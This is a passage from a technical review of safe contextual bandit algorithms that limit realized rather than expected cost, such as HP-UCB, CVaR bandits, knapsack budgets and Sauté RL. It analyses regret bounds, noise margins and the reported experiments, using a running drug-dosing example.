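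The bound also grows as τ falls, whereas the regret in the running example shrinks. In that example, the exact formula for the lost dose is proportional to τ, and the estimation error doesn't depend on τ because HP-UCB divides every outcome by g(α). Halving the threshold therefore halves the regret. But Pacchiano and colleagues found in simulations of LC-LUCB that learning became harder as the threshold fell. In their model, smaller actions provide less informative data.

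Dragazis and Pacchiano call their bound tight because no algorithm can improve on d√T for linear bandits in general. They do not prove a lower bound for their own model, in which the learner chooses only the dose, not the contexts. A better rate is possible in at least one special case, where every patient is known to benefit and contexts don't depend on past outcomes. The learner then treats everyone, so noise doesn't affect which contexts enter the data. Each prediction needs a margin narrower by a factor of about √d, which reduces regret to order √(dT). The same rate may or may not be possible when the learner must also decide whom to treat.

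### The non-linear bound and the eluder dimension

When reward and cost are not linear in the context, the proof replaces each margin with a width, which is the largest difference between two functions in the confidence set at the current patient's context. The two losses are then at most the reward width and 1/τ times the cost width, respectively. Dragazis and Pacchiano bound the sum of the widths using the eluder dimension.

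Russo and Van Roy, in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, introduce the idea with a politician who hides her position from reporters but must tell them something new each time. The dimension corresponds to how long she can continue before they can work out her position. Formally, a context X is ε-independent of earlier contexts X₁, …, Xₙ if the class contains two functions f and f′ with

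√(Σ(f(Xᵢ) − f′(Xᵢ))²) ≤ ε and f(X) − f′(X) > ε

The functions give nearly the same values on everything seen so far but different values for the new patient. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every context is ε′-independent of the contexts before it.

Russo and Van Roy prove that the width can exceed ε in at most

(4ρ/ε² + 1) · D

rounds, where D is the eluder dimension and ρ is the squared radius of the confidence set. With 1,000 candidate functions and the earlier value ρ = 23, a width above 0.5 can occur in at most about 369D rounds. Wide margins are therefore rare, and adding up the widths at all scales gives a total of order √(DρT). Applied to both outcomes, this gives a regret bound of order

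√(DᵣρᵣT) + (1/τ)√(D_cρ_cT)

where the subscripts r and c refer to reward and cost. For linear functions, the eluder dimension and the squared radius are both of order d up to logarithms, so the bound again grows like d√T.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) notes that the dimension of a finite class is at most the number of functions minus one. Some classes reach this maximum. Suppose there are 1,000 types of patient and 1,000 candidate cost functions, each of which assigns a high cost to a different type and zero to the rest. Treating a type that turns out to be safe rules out only one candidate, so up to 999 types can be informative in turn. Russo and Van Roy use a class like this to show that a class can be easy to predict with but hard to explore. A model that always predicts zero is right for 999 of the 1,000 types, but finding the exception can take nearly 1,000 trials.

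The dimension can also be too large for the bound to be useful. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states that it is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron, a basic unit of neural networks whose output is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones. The regret theorem therefore guarantees little for a designer who wants to predict harm with a neural network.

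Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, a limit on every single action does not extend to general non-linear costs, because some safe actions may be impossible to explore safely. The non-linear version can enforce such a limit because, in the dose model, only the cost's dependence on the context is unknown. The cost is proportional to the known g(α), so a small enough dose is safe for every patient and still reveals the cost of a larger one.

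### The reward that regret does not count

The violation probability δ does not appear in either bound because the benchmark must satisfy the same realized-cost constraint as the learner. In the proof, both limits include the noise margin m, which cancels when one subtracts c(X) + m from c̃ + m.

In the running example, the best policy earns 0.199 per patient under the realized-cost rule and 0.5 under the expected-cost rule. The difference of 0.301 does not shrink with more data, so it adds up to 301 after 1,000 patients and 3,014 after 10,000. The table compares this difference with the loss from learning, using the settings of the previous section and again fixing the cost estimate at its true value of 1. The expected-cost learner is HP-UCB without the noise margin, and the last column assumes normal noise.

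| Rule | Best possible reward, 10,000 patients | Regret | Reward earned | Costs above τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realized cost, δ = 0.01 | 1,986 | 48 | 1,938 | about 8 |
| Expected cost | 5,000 | 288 | 4,712 | about 4,500 |

The realized-cost learner has a sixth of the expected-cost learner's regret but less than half its reward. Its regret is low because the noise margin makes the dose less sensitive to errors in the estimate. Near the limit, an error of 0.01 in the expected cost of a full dose changes the dose by 0.005 without the margin and by 0.0008 with it. Tightening δ to 0.001 would reduce the change with the margin to 0.0006, so both regret and reward would fall further.

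For the lost 3,014, the designer gets about 4,500 fewer patients with a cost above the threshold. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to such a patient. It probably isn't if the threshold marks a mild headache, but if it marks liver failure, the expected-cost rule is not a serious option.

Part of the lost reward comes from the loose tail bound. With the exact normal limit of 0.231, the best policy would gain another 325 in reward over 10,000 patients. In this example, not knowing the shape of the noise reduces reward by almost seven times as much as not knowing the weights.

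### Violations in the synthetic tests

For their synthetic experiments, Dragazis and Pacchiano drew θ, μ and the contexts as random vectors of length 1, with 5 or 10 dimensions. They ran each configuration for 10,000 rounds with five random seeds. They also compared how often costs exceeded the threshold under HP-UCB and under a baseline that limits expected cost, for ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1. Three of the ten are enough to show the pattern:

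| Threshold τ | HP-UCB | Expected-cost baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 23.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 20.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.02% | 13.2% |

The paper doesn't explain why one column is constant and the other falls, but the algorithm and the set-up suggest an answer. A patient who receives HP-UCB's highest safe dose, when that is below the full dose, has a cost above τ exactly when

ξ > c̃ − c(X) + m

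The threshold τ cancels out of the condition for a violation, because a lower τ reduces the dose in proportion. It also doesn't affect the estimates or the decision to treat. If the runs at different thresholds used the same random seeds and no patient received the full dose, the violations would occur in the same rounds at every threshold, so the ten results for HP-UCB would amount to only one independent result.

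Under the baseline, patients whose expected cost at the full dose is above τ receive a dose with an expected cost close to τ. With symmetric noise, the realized cost exceeds τ for nearly half of them. Patients whose expected cost at the full dose is below τ can receive that dose, with some margin for noise. Raising τ moves more patients into this group and widens their margin, so violations become rarer. The violation rate stays below 25% because θ is random, so the drug harms about half of the patients on average. A learner that recognizes these patients gives them no drug, and a dose of zero never violates the constraint.

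A rough calculation supports this explanation. If d = 5, the noise is normal with scale 1, δ = 0.01, and the learner already knows the weights, the baseline would exceed the threshold in about 20% of rounds at τ = 0.1 and 9% at τ = 1. HP-UCB would do so in 0.06% of rounds at every threshold, and pessimism during learning would lower that further. These numbers are close enough to the reported ones to make the explanation plausible, but the settings are guesses. For the experiments, Dragazis and Pacchiano do not state δ, δ′, the noise scale, the noise distribution, the curve g, or which dimension the violation rates refer to. Without δ, a reader cannot tell whether 0.02% is close to the permitted rate or far below it. If δ was 0.01, it is a fiftieth of that rate.

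The more serious omission is reward. A policy that never treats anyone has a violation rate of zero, so a low rate is only impressive if the learner also earns reward. Under the same guessed settings, the best realized-cost policy would earn about 5% of what the best expected-cost policy earns at τ = 0.1, and about a third at τ = 1. Dragazis and Pacchiano argue that a direct comparison with the expected-cost method is not entirely appropriate, because the two methods have different constraints. That is a good reason not to compare their regret, but their total rewards can still be compared because total reward doesn't depend on a benchmark. A fairer test would lower the expected-cost method's threshold until its violation rate matched HP-UCB's, and then compare the rewards.

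### A cheaper variant with random exploration

The synthetic tests compare the regret of HP-UCB with that of a variant of ε-greedy, a standard method that explores at random in a fixed share of rounds. With probability ε, the variant gives the cautious dose that HP-UCB uses for the first patient, and otherwise it follows HP-UCB. Its main advantage is speed, because it doesn't compute the optimistic and pessimistic estimates in exploratory rounds. Dragazis and Pacchiano report that ε = 0.5 gave regret comparable to HP-UCB's at τ = 0.5.

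This similarity is unlikely to last in longer runs. With ε fixed at 0.5, half of all patients keep receiving the starting dose however accurate the learner's estimates become, so regret generally grows in proportion to T. In the running example, each exploratory round adds 0.033 to regret. The variant's regret would reach about 190 after 10,000 patients, compared with 48 for HP-UCB. Although the starting dose satisfies the realized-cost limit, the variant also gives the drug to patients for whom its estimates already predict harm on average, which would be hard to defend in a trial.

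### The battery test

Dragazis and Pacchiano also tested HP-UCB on NASA measurements of lithium-ion batteries, with the current as the dose, the voltage change as the reward and the temperature as the cost. NASA's catalogue entry, *Randomized Battery Usage 1*, lists four cells of the same 18650 format, although Dragazis and Pacchiano describe the data as covering four types of battery. The cells went through long sequences of randomly chosen charging and discharging currents.

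Dragazis and Pacchiano built each context by writing all the information from the previous five time steps as text, which the language model Gemma converted into a vector of 2,048 numbers. They then fitted linear weights to about half of the data, roughly 100,000 samples, and treated these weights as the true θ and μ when testing on the rest.

This procedure lets regret be calculated because the best dose is known in every round. However, the true expected outcomes are linear by construction, so the test cannot show whether a linear model predicts temperature well enough to keep a real battery safe. It also cannot show how the learner's choices affect later rounds. A high current heats the cell for some time afterwards, but the contexts come from recordings in which NASA's random sequence had already set the currents.

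HP-UCB can run with 2,048-dimensional contexts. In the test, it took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with two minutes for a baseline that already had the true weights. The regret theorem gives no useful guarantee at this scale, because d√T is about 650,000 for 100,000 rounds.

For the batteries, Dragazis and Pacchiano report the regret of HP-UCB and the ε-greedy variant at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2. They do not report how often the temperature exceeded the threshold, and they do not include the expected-cost method. The only evidence that HP-UCB reduces violations is therefore the comparison across thresholds, which appears to use synthetic data. They did not test the algorithm on patient data because large, detailed medical datasets are hard to obtain, and they leave clinical dosing to future work.

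## When the size or shape of the noise is unknown

HP-UCB's noise margin is valid only if the noise is sub-Gaussian and the designer knows its scale κ or an upper bound on it. Other methods assume less about the noise, but they give a much lower dose, need much more data or offer a weaker guarantee.

### The margin under different assumptions

Suppose the designer knows only the standard deviation σ of the noise. Cantelli's inequality then gives

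P(ξ ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(σ² + ε²)

The proof applies Markov's inequality to (ξ + u)² and minimizes the resulting bound over u. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a margin of σ√((1 − δ)/δ). The table shows the effect on the running example, where the standard deviation is 0.5.

| Known about the noise | Margin at δ = 0.01 | Highest dose | Margin at δ = 0.001 | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with known σ | 2.33σ | 0.231 | 3.09σ | 0.196 |
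| Sub-Gaussian, with κ = σ | 3.03σ | 0.199 | 3.72σ | 0.175 |
| Only σ | 9.95σ | 0.084 | 31.6σ | 0.030 |

Cantelli's margin is wide because it has to cover rare, severe reactions. Suppose one patient in 100 reacts badly and the other 99 all do equally well, slightly better than average. If the standard deviation is σ, the bad reaction lies 9.95σ above the mean. Early data can easily include no bad reactions, and the noise then looks like zero.

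The second row of the table depends on κ being equal to σ, which is true for normal noise but not in general. For the rare reaction, the smallest valid κ is about 3.28σ, so the sub-Gaussian margin is 9.96σ, almost the same as Cantelli's. If a designer measures σ correctly but enters it as κ, up to 9.8% of costs could exceed the threshold instead of 1%, by Cantelli's inequality.

Dragazis and Pacchiano point out that bounded costs give a valid κ directly. The standard result sets κ to half the range of the noise. This value works for the confidence sets but is useless for the noise margin, which is wider than the noise's entire range whenever δ is below 13.5%. If a full dose in the running example always costs between 0 and 4, κ is 2 and the dose limit is 0.071, even though a dose of 0.125 can never cost more than 0.5.

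### Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

The formal definition of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst δ share of outcomes, uses the lowest level v that the cost stays at or below with probability at least 1 − δ:

CVaR = v + E[max(C − v, 0)]/δ

CVaR describes realized costs, so it doesn't approach the expected cost as data accumulate. With normal noise and δ = 0.01, limiting CVaR to τ widens the margin from 2.33σ to 2.67σ and lowers the dose from 0.231 to 0.214.

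Dragazis and Pacchiano's margin is wide enough for this stricter limit. By Jensen's inequality, the average noise over the worst δ share is at most log(E[exp(sξ)]/δ)/s for every positive s. Applying the sub-Gaussian condition and minimizing over s gives κ√(2 log(1/δ)), the same margin as before. At a dose of 0.199, the worst 1% of costs therefore average at most 0.5 if κ is valid. Cantelli's margin is also wide enough for the stricter limit.

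Bandit algorithms can also estimate CVaR from data. *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits* (Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan, 2020) proposes Risk-Constrained Lower Confidence Bound (RC-LCB) for a finite set of options without contexts. RC-LCB estimates each option's CVaR by averaging its worst observed losses. Among the options that could still plausibly satisfy the CVaR limit, it plays the one with the lowest plausible mean loss.

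RC-LCB is thus optimistic about risk, whereas HP-UCB is pessimistic about cost. It will try an option with a low mean and a dangerous tail until the data rule that option out. Kagrecha and colleagues bound the number of such trials by a quantity of order

log T/(δ²Δ²)

where Δ is the amount by which the option's CVaR exceeds the limit. Moving from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.01 multiplies this bound by 25. (The true increase is probably smaller for light tails, since the variance of the estimate then grows only like 1/δ.) The share of risky choices does shrink to zero over a long run, but the patients who receive them early have no protection.

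The algorithm also needs a known sub-Gaussian scale, although a variant works with a known bound on a weaker moment. At the end, the algorithm reports whether any option appears to meet the limit. If an option does meet it, the chance that the algorithm reports none is at most 1/T.

Assuming normal costs should make the task easier, because CVaR then depends only on the mean and the standard deviation. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits* (Chang, Zhu and Tan, 2020) makes this assumption and reports lower regret than RC-LCB in simulations. However, its formula for the CVaR of a normal cost multiplies the mean by (1 − δ)/δ, which is 99 at δ = 0.01. The correct coefficient is 1. For a full dose in the running example, the correct CVaR is 2.33, but the paper's formula gives about 100. The algorithm therefore enforces a different limit from the one the paper describes,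 which makes the comparison with RC-LCB hard to interpret.

### Learning the tail with a different loss function

Least squares estimates the mean, but other loss functions estimate other features of the distribution. To learn the 99% quantile, one can penalize a prediction by 0.99 for each unit the outcome is above it and by 0.01 for each unit the outcome is below it. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is the 99% quantile.

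Saux and Maillard (2023), in *Risk-aware linear bandits with convex loss*, use losses of this general kind in contextual bandits. They model a chosen risk measure of the reward, rather than its mean, as linear in the context. The learner maximizes that measure and has no separate cost limit. They leave CVaR to later work because no single loss function has CVaR alone as its minimizer.

Ayala-Romero, Garcia-Saavedra and Costa-Perez (2023), in *Risk-Aware Continuous Control with Neural Contextual Bandits*, study continuous actions with cost limits. They train one neural network, called a critic, for the reward and one for each cost. Each critic predicts quantiles of its reward or cost for a given context and action. Another network, the actor, picks the action. It is trained to maximize the mean reward minus a penalty of 2.5 times the amount by which the 99.5% quantile of a cost exceeds that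 cost's limit.

This method targets realized costs and makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, but it has no formal safety guarantee. The penalty lets the actor exceed the limit on the cost quantile by 0.1 if that raises the reward by more than 0.25. During training, the method also adds random noise to the actions to explore. The critics learn from at most 2,000 stored observations at a time. Only about ten of these would lie above the true 99.5% quantile, spread across all contexts and actions, so the networks have to interpolate the tail from very few examples.

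Ayala-Romero and colleagues tested the method on a 5G mobile network. Every 100 milliseconds, the learner decided how to divide signal processing between energy-saving processors and faster accelerators that use more power. The constraint was on the share of data blocks processed before their deadline. At one fixed setting, a rule based only on average reliability would have missed the required level 35% of the time. The full method kept the average shortfall near zero and used 8.5% more power than a version whose critics learned only means. These results show the average size of the violations, but not whether violations occurred in fewer than 0.5% of rounds, as the 99.5% quantile is meant to ensure.

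### Safe Bayesian optimization usually limits the mean

Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting of an expensive experiment. It uses a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that gives a prediction and a margin of uncertainty for each setting. Safe versions restrict the search to settings that probably satisfy a constraint.

The constraint normally applies to an underlying function, and noise affects only the measurements of it. The safety margin therefore shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. In the running example, such a method would eventually allow a dose of 0.5, as any expected-cost limit does. In this literature, "robust to unknown noise" usually means that the learner can still estimate the underlying function.

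#### Online conformal prediction

Safe Bayesian optimization typically requires a known limit on how irregular the constraint function can be. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) remove this requirement by adjusting the learner's uncertainty margin after every round. A running score rises by η(1 − a) after a violation and falls by ηa after a safe round, where a is a little below the tolerated share of violations and η is a step size. A higher score widens the margin. Once the score reaches 1, the margin is infinite and the learner can use only settings that the designer already knows to be safe.

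The score can therefore never rise much above 1, which caps the number of violations. If it starts at zero, there are at most

a(T − 1) + 1 + 1/η

violations in T rounds. The designer chooses a so that this equals the tolerated number. With η = 1 and a tolerance of 1%, a is positive only if the run lasts more than 200 rounds. In a run of 1,000 rounds, two violations at the start would confine the learner to the known safe settings for the next 120 rounds or so.

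This guarantee requires the learner to detect when a violation has occurred. If the constraint is on the underlying function and the measurements are noisy, the learner can't do this with certainty. Zhang and colleagues give a second version for that case, but it requires a known bound on the tail of the noise, which is unavailable here.

A limit on realized cost avoids this difficulty because the learner observes whether C exceeded τ. A designer could cap the share of exceedances over the whole run by counting them in the score, whatever the size or shape of the noise. This requires a fallback whose cost never exceeds τ, such as a dose of zero in Dragazis and Pacchiano's model. But because the cap applies to the whole run rather than to each patient, some patients would go untreated only because earlier patients' costs had exceeded τ by chance.

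Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, apply the same score to a comparison with standard care. A violation occurs when a patient's outcome is worse than it would have been under the standard treatment by more than a set tolerance. Since nobody observes that patient's outcome under the standard treatment, Avery et al. bound it using older data. They fit a predictor to one part of the data, record its errors on the rest, and add a high quantile of those errors to the prediction for the new patient.

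The calculation treats the new patient's unknown error as infinite. A bound that fails 1% of the time is therefore finite only with at least 99 calibration patients. The 1% is an average over patients, so the bound can fail more often for some types of patient than for others. Avery and colleagues tested the method on a chemical reaction simulator and on film ratings.

#### Scenario programming

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, bound the noise by simulating it. They draw m samples from a noise model and use the largest absolute value as the bound. With a single function to learn, the number of samples must satisfy

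(1 − δ)ᵐ ≤ p

where p is the tolerated chance that the samples are misleading. For δ = 0.01 and p = 0.001, m is 688. A computer can usually draw these in an instant, and the same procedure works for normal noise, heavy-tailed noise and noise that depends on the action.

However, the designer needs a noise distribution to sample from. If only a sub-Gaussian scale is known, Tokmak and colleagues suggest normal noise of that scale as a conservative substitute, but it isn't always conservative. In the rare-reaction example, 1% of patients have noise of 3.03κ, whereas normal noise has a 1% chance of exceeding only 2.33κ.

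Their safety guarantee again applies to the underlying function. The published proof also has a gap, because it bounds the noise in each round with probability 1 − δ, but each round's confidence interval depends on the noise in all earlier rounds. With δ = 0.1, as in their experiments, the chance that 200 independent bounds all hold could be almost zero. The intervals may well be valid anyway, because they depend on the total size of the noise and the simulated maxima are much larger than typical noise.

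The experiments also provide weaker support than they first appear to. In a synthetic test with heavy-tailed noise that grew in proportion to the action, the new method stayed safe and a standard method violated the constraint. But the standard method assumed a noise scale of 0.00001, while the actual standard deviation was 0.22 at an action of 1. Any method would struggle with an error that large, even without heavy tails. The second test tuned two controller settings for a simulated Franka robot arm and had no violations in 200 trials, but the noise was normal with the same spread at every setting.

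For a limit on realized cost, the simulation step is enough, because the largest simulated value could be used directly as the noise margin m in HP-UCB.

### Certifying a tail by counting

Instead of modelling the noise, a designer can count how often costs exceed the limit and allow for sampling error. Kim and Jang do this for the total cost of a treatment strategy, so their limit applies to the realized outcome. They accept a strategy if at most a share ε of its n independent cost samples is over budget. With probability at least 1 − p, the true exceedance probability of every accepted strategy is then at most

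ε + √(log(2G/p)/(2n))

where G is the number of candidate strategies.

One application uses data from a trial of Drink Less, an app for reducing alcohol consumption, where the cost is the number of notifications sent. With 349 participants, 17 strategies and p = 0.05, the correction is about 0.10, so a nominal tolerance of 0.2 becomes a certified tolerance of about 0.30. Reducing the correction to 0.01 would take about 32,600 participants.

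Part of this correction is needed only because the formula holds for every possible budget at once. If the budget is fixed in advance, an exact binomial calculation certifies about 0.26 from the same data. The improvement is much larger for small tolerances. If none of the 17 strategies ever went over budget, 580 participants would be enough to certify all of them at 1%.

These certificates apply when the designer evaluates a set of fixed strategies and then chooses one. A bandit changes its dose as it learns, so its past costs are not repeated samples from the policy it will follow next.

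### Why small tolerances need so much data

Without an assumption about the shape of the noise, the number of observations needed grows roughly as 1/δ, because an event with probability δ occurs about once in 1/δ observations. The table gives the smallest useful sample sizes. The last two rows assume that no observation exceeds the limit.

| Type of guarantee | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
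| Finite conformal bound, correct on average | 99 | 999 |
| One dose, 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 |
| 17 strategies together, 95% confidence | 580 | 5,827 |

The observations also have to share a noise distribution. If each dose and each type of patient has its own, the learner needs a sample of this size for every combination.

In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, the learner can avoid this problem by estimating the noise ξ from the data. It divides each cost by g(α) and subtracts the estimated mean. If ξ has the same distribution for everyone, the learner can pool these estimates across all doses and patients. With 299 estimates, the largest is an upper bound on the 99% quantile with 95% confidence, ignoring errors in the estimated means. For normal noise, this bound would typically be about 2.8σ, which gives a dose of 0.207. With 10,000 estimates, the 84th largest gives a bound with the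 same confidence. It would typically be about 2.4σ, which raises the dose to 0.228, close to the 0.231 that a designer who knew the distribution would allow. The learner could therefore exceed HP-UCB's limit of 0.199 without knowing κ, although the first few hundred patients would still need a margin based on some assumption.

Pooling requires stronger assumptions about the noise than HP-UCB, which allows its shape to differ between patients as long as κ covers all of them. A pooled quantile can hide a vulnerable group. If 5% of patients have a rare gene variant and a fifth of them react badly to the drug, the overall reaction rate is only 1%, so the pooled data would meet the tolerance even though patients with the variant face a 20% risk. The same problem can arise if a side effect appears only above a certain dose, since data from lower doses do not show it. Dragazis and Pacchiano leave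 noise that changes with the dose in more general ways to future work.

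## Limits on total realized cost

A limit on total cost links the rounds because every outcome uses up part of a shared budget. Under a per-round limit, by contrast, one patient's bad reaction does not reduce the next patient's allowance. With a total limit, a dose that costs 0.3 is safe if 0.5 of the budget remains but unsafe if only 0.2 remains. The learner therefore has to track the remaining budget and may have to save some of it for later rounds.

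### Stopping when the budget runs out

In a bandit with knapsacks, each action brings a reward and uses up part of a fixed budget. The learner stops when the budget is gone, or switches to a null action with no cost and no reward. Because the learner tracks the costs that actually occurred, the limit on the realized total holds however badly it has estimated the costs. Only the last cost incurred can push the total over budget. If no single cost can exceed 1, the learner can prevent this by stopping when less than 1 remains. With normally distributed noise, a single cost has no upper bound, so no reserve can rule out going over budget.

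Stopping loses little reward when the budget is large. Suppose 1,000 patients in the running example share a budget of 500, and each receives a dose of 0.5. With normal noise, the budget runs out early in about half of all runs, but on average only about six patients go untreated, which loses about 3 of the 500 units of reward. A learner that lowered every dose until the tail bound kept the total within 500 with 99% probability would lose about 23 units. With stopping, however, the whole loss falls on the last patients.

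### Small budgets and the price of cost

The learner still has to decide whom to treat, because budget spent on patients who benefit little is not available for those who benefit more. A common solution is to pick the action in each round with the highest estimated reward minus a weight λ times the estimated cost, and to raise λ when the learner spends the budget too fast. The ideal weight λ* is the extra reward the best policy would get from one more unit of budget. In the running example, λ* is 1.

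Earlier algorithms for contextual versions of this problem needed a total budget of at least order T^(3/4), which is about 31,600 for a million rounds. Chzhen, Giraud and colleagues (2023) reduced this to about √T, or 1,000 for the same number of rounds, in *Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness*. In their fairness application, the costs measure differences between groups, so they can be positive or negative, and the total should be as close to zero as possible. Random fluctuations alone move such a total by about √T, so a much smaller budget would be unrealistic.

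Chzhen and colleagues aim to keep the realized total within the budget, and their regret is of order ‖λ*‖√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. When there are several kinds of cost, λ* has one entry for each. This rate is plausible because a learner must hold back a reserve of order √T to absorb fluctuations of that size, and each unit it holds back lowers its reward by λ*.

The √T in this rate can be misleading, since λ* may grow as the budget shrinks. Guo and Liu (2025), in *On Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks in Small Budget Regime*, also allow budgets of order √T. If some policy satisfies the constraints with a fixed amount of slack, their regret is of order

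(1 + ν*/b)√T

where ν* is the best average reward per round and b is the budget per round. A budget of 1,000 for a million rounds gives b = 0.001. If reward always requires spending, as in the running example, ν* is also 0.001 and the ratio is 1. But if most of the reward is free and ν* is 0.5, the ratio is 500, and the bound exceeds the 500,000 units of reward that the best policy could earn. Liu (2025), in *On Preference-based Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks*, obtains the same dependence on the budget for a learner that receives preferences as feedback.

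### When the order of patients is unpredictable

These results assume that contexts are drawn independently from one distribution. *Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2026) lets an adversary choose them. Its main algorithm continues after the budget is exhausted, and the paper bounds the expected overspending rather than the realized total. When costs are never negative, expected regret is of order √T, but the expected overspending can be of order B log T + √T, where B is the budget. Over a million rounds, log T is about 13.8, so the guarantee allows the learner to spend many times its budget.

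Sarkar and Sinha prove that a logarithmic factor is unavoidable. In a small version of their argument, 100 patients arrive in ten groups of ten, and the budget covers ten treatments. A treatment brings a benefit of 1 in the first group, 2 in the second, and so on, but after some group the drug stops working for everyone. A policy that knew which group was the last to benefit would save all ten treatments for it.

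The learner doesn't know the future, so the best it can do is divide its treatments among the groups in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/10. These numbers add up to 2.93, so the learner can guarantee only 1/2.93, or 34%, of the best policy's reward. To match that policy, it would need about 29 treatments instead of ten. The sum grows logarithmically with the number of groups. The argument holds even if the learner only has to respect the budget on average, so the difficulty comes from not knowing the future and would remain even if costs had no noise.

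### Conservative bandits

A hospital may be willing to try new treatments only if overall results never fall far behind its current practice. Conservative bandits enforce this by comparing two running totals. In the version of Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, cost is the quantity that the learner tries to minimize, and after every round t it must satisfy

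h₁ + … + hₜ ≤ (1 + a)(b₁ + … + bₜ)

Here hᵢ is the expected cost of the learner's action in round i, bᵢ is the expected cost of the baseline policy's action, and a is the tolerated excess, such as 0.1 for 10%. With high probability, the inequality holds in all rounds simultaneously. It limits the total expected cost, so noise can still push the total realized cost over the limit, typically by an amount that grows like √t.

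Each round of standard practice adds credit for later experiments. If the baseline cost is always 0.4 and a is 0.1, each round's allowance is 0.44, so a baseline round adds 0.04 of credit. An untested action that might cost 1 exceeds the allowance by 0.56, so the learner has to use the baseline 14 times before trying that action once. The patient who receives the untested action may still have an expected cost of 1. Some authors also use "conservative" for limits without such credit, such as the per-round rule in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*.

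Deb and colleagues handle nonlinear costs, including those that a neural network predicts. Their algorithm draws a candidate action at random, favouring actions with low predicted costs. It plays the candidate if the predicted running total plus a safety margin stays within the limit, and otherwise it plays the baseline action. With m earlier trials, the margin is

16√(m(r + log(4/δ′)))

where r, which is at least 1, bounds the prediction method's own regret. This is very cautious. At δ′ = 0.05, the margin after one trial is at least 37, so with a credit of 0.04 per round the learner would need more than 900 baseline rounds before its second trial. Before the first trial, on the other hand, m is zero and so is the margin, and the learner relies on a prediction without any data behind it. Counting the upcoming trial in m would avoid this.

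The caution matters less over a long run, because the margin grows like √m while the credit grows linearly with the number of rounds. For K actions and a neural network, regret is of order √(KT) + K/a, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### From a total to a limit on each step

The remaining budget can serve as a limit on each step's cost if costs are never negative. The running total then never falls, so it is within the budget at the end exactly when it is within the budget after every step.

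Suppose one patient receives four doses and may suffer a total cost of at most 1. The cost per unit of dose varies between 0 and 2, with a mean of 1. A dose is certain to be safe if it is at most half of the remaining budget. The table shows one possible course of treatment, in which the patient always receives the largest such dose.

| Step | Remaining budget | Highest safe dose | Cost per unit of dose | Realized cost |
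|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

The total is 0.97. If the first dose had cost 0.30 instead of 0.60, the second dose could have been 0.35 instead of 0.20. The limit therefore depends on realized costs, although the calculation uses only the worst case for the next step.

This conversion fails if costs can be negative. Costs of 1.2 and −0.5 add up to 0.7, which is within the budget, but the first cost exceeds the per-step limit.

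Knowing the highest safe dose is also not enough to choose well. Suppose there are two doses, and each unit of the second brings three times as much benefit as a unit of the first. Giving the highest safe dose in both rounds brings an expected reward of 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.25, while giving nothing in the first round and 0.5 in the second brings 1.5. A contextual bandit that treats each round separately would overlook the better plan, so the learner needs reinforcement learning or some other way to plan ahead.

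### Sauté RL

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the information that the learner sees at each step and subtracts every realized cost from it. If the budget becomes negative, a large penalty replaces the ordinary task loss. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the modified task without a separate constraint.

With an infinite penalty, any policy with a finite expected loss must keep the realized total within the budget with probability one. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so a small chance of exceeding the budget can be worthwhile if the gain is large enough. Raising the penalty helps only up to a point. In one task, increasing it from 200 to 10,000 led to more runs with extreme costs, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

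Sootla and colleagues trained three standard algorithms this way to swing up a simulated pendulum. For each algorithm, they tested policies from five training runs 100 times each, and every test stayed within the budget. Some runs of methods that limit average cost exceeded it. They describe their policies as safe with probability one, but 500 tests without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 0.6%. In a harder navigation task, a few runs did exceed the budget.

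The learner needs to see its remaining budget. When Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the learner's input in a double-pendulum test but kept the penalty, the policy became overcautious and left much of the budget unused. The methods that limit average cost were careful from some starting positions and reckless from others. Showing the learner its budget also lets one policy serve several limits. A policy trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 worked well at 40 and 80.

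The method does not limit costs during training. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a bandit that learns from patients has no separate training phase.

### When safe experiments run out

Knapsack algorithms and Sauté RL both observe how much of their budget they have used. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies a machine where this usage is hidden. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses a command u between 0 and 1, earns a reward of u, and uses up θu² of a fixed safety margin, where the wear parameter θ is unknown. The learner never observes the margin, only a noisy reading of θu.

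Suppose the margin is 2, the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, and the machine is either healthy (θ = 0) or worn (θ = 1). Given θ, the commands determine the wear exactly, so its realized and expected totals are equal, and the only uncertainty about wear comes from θ. For either machine, the learner must keep total wear within the margin for the whole run with probability at least 1 − T⁻².

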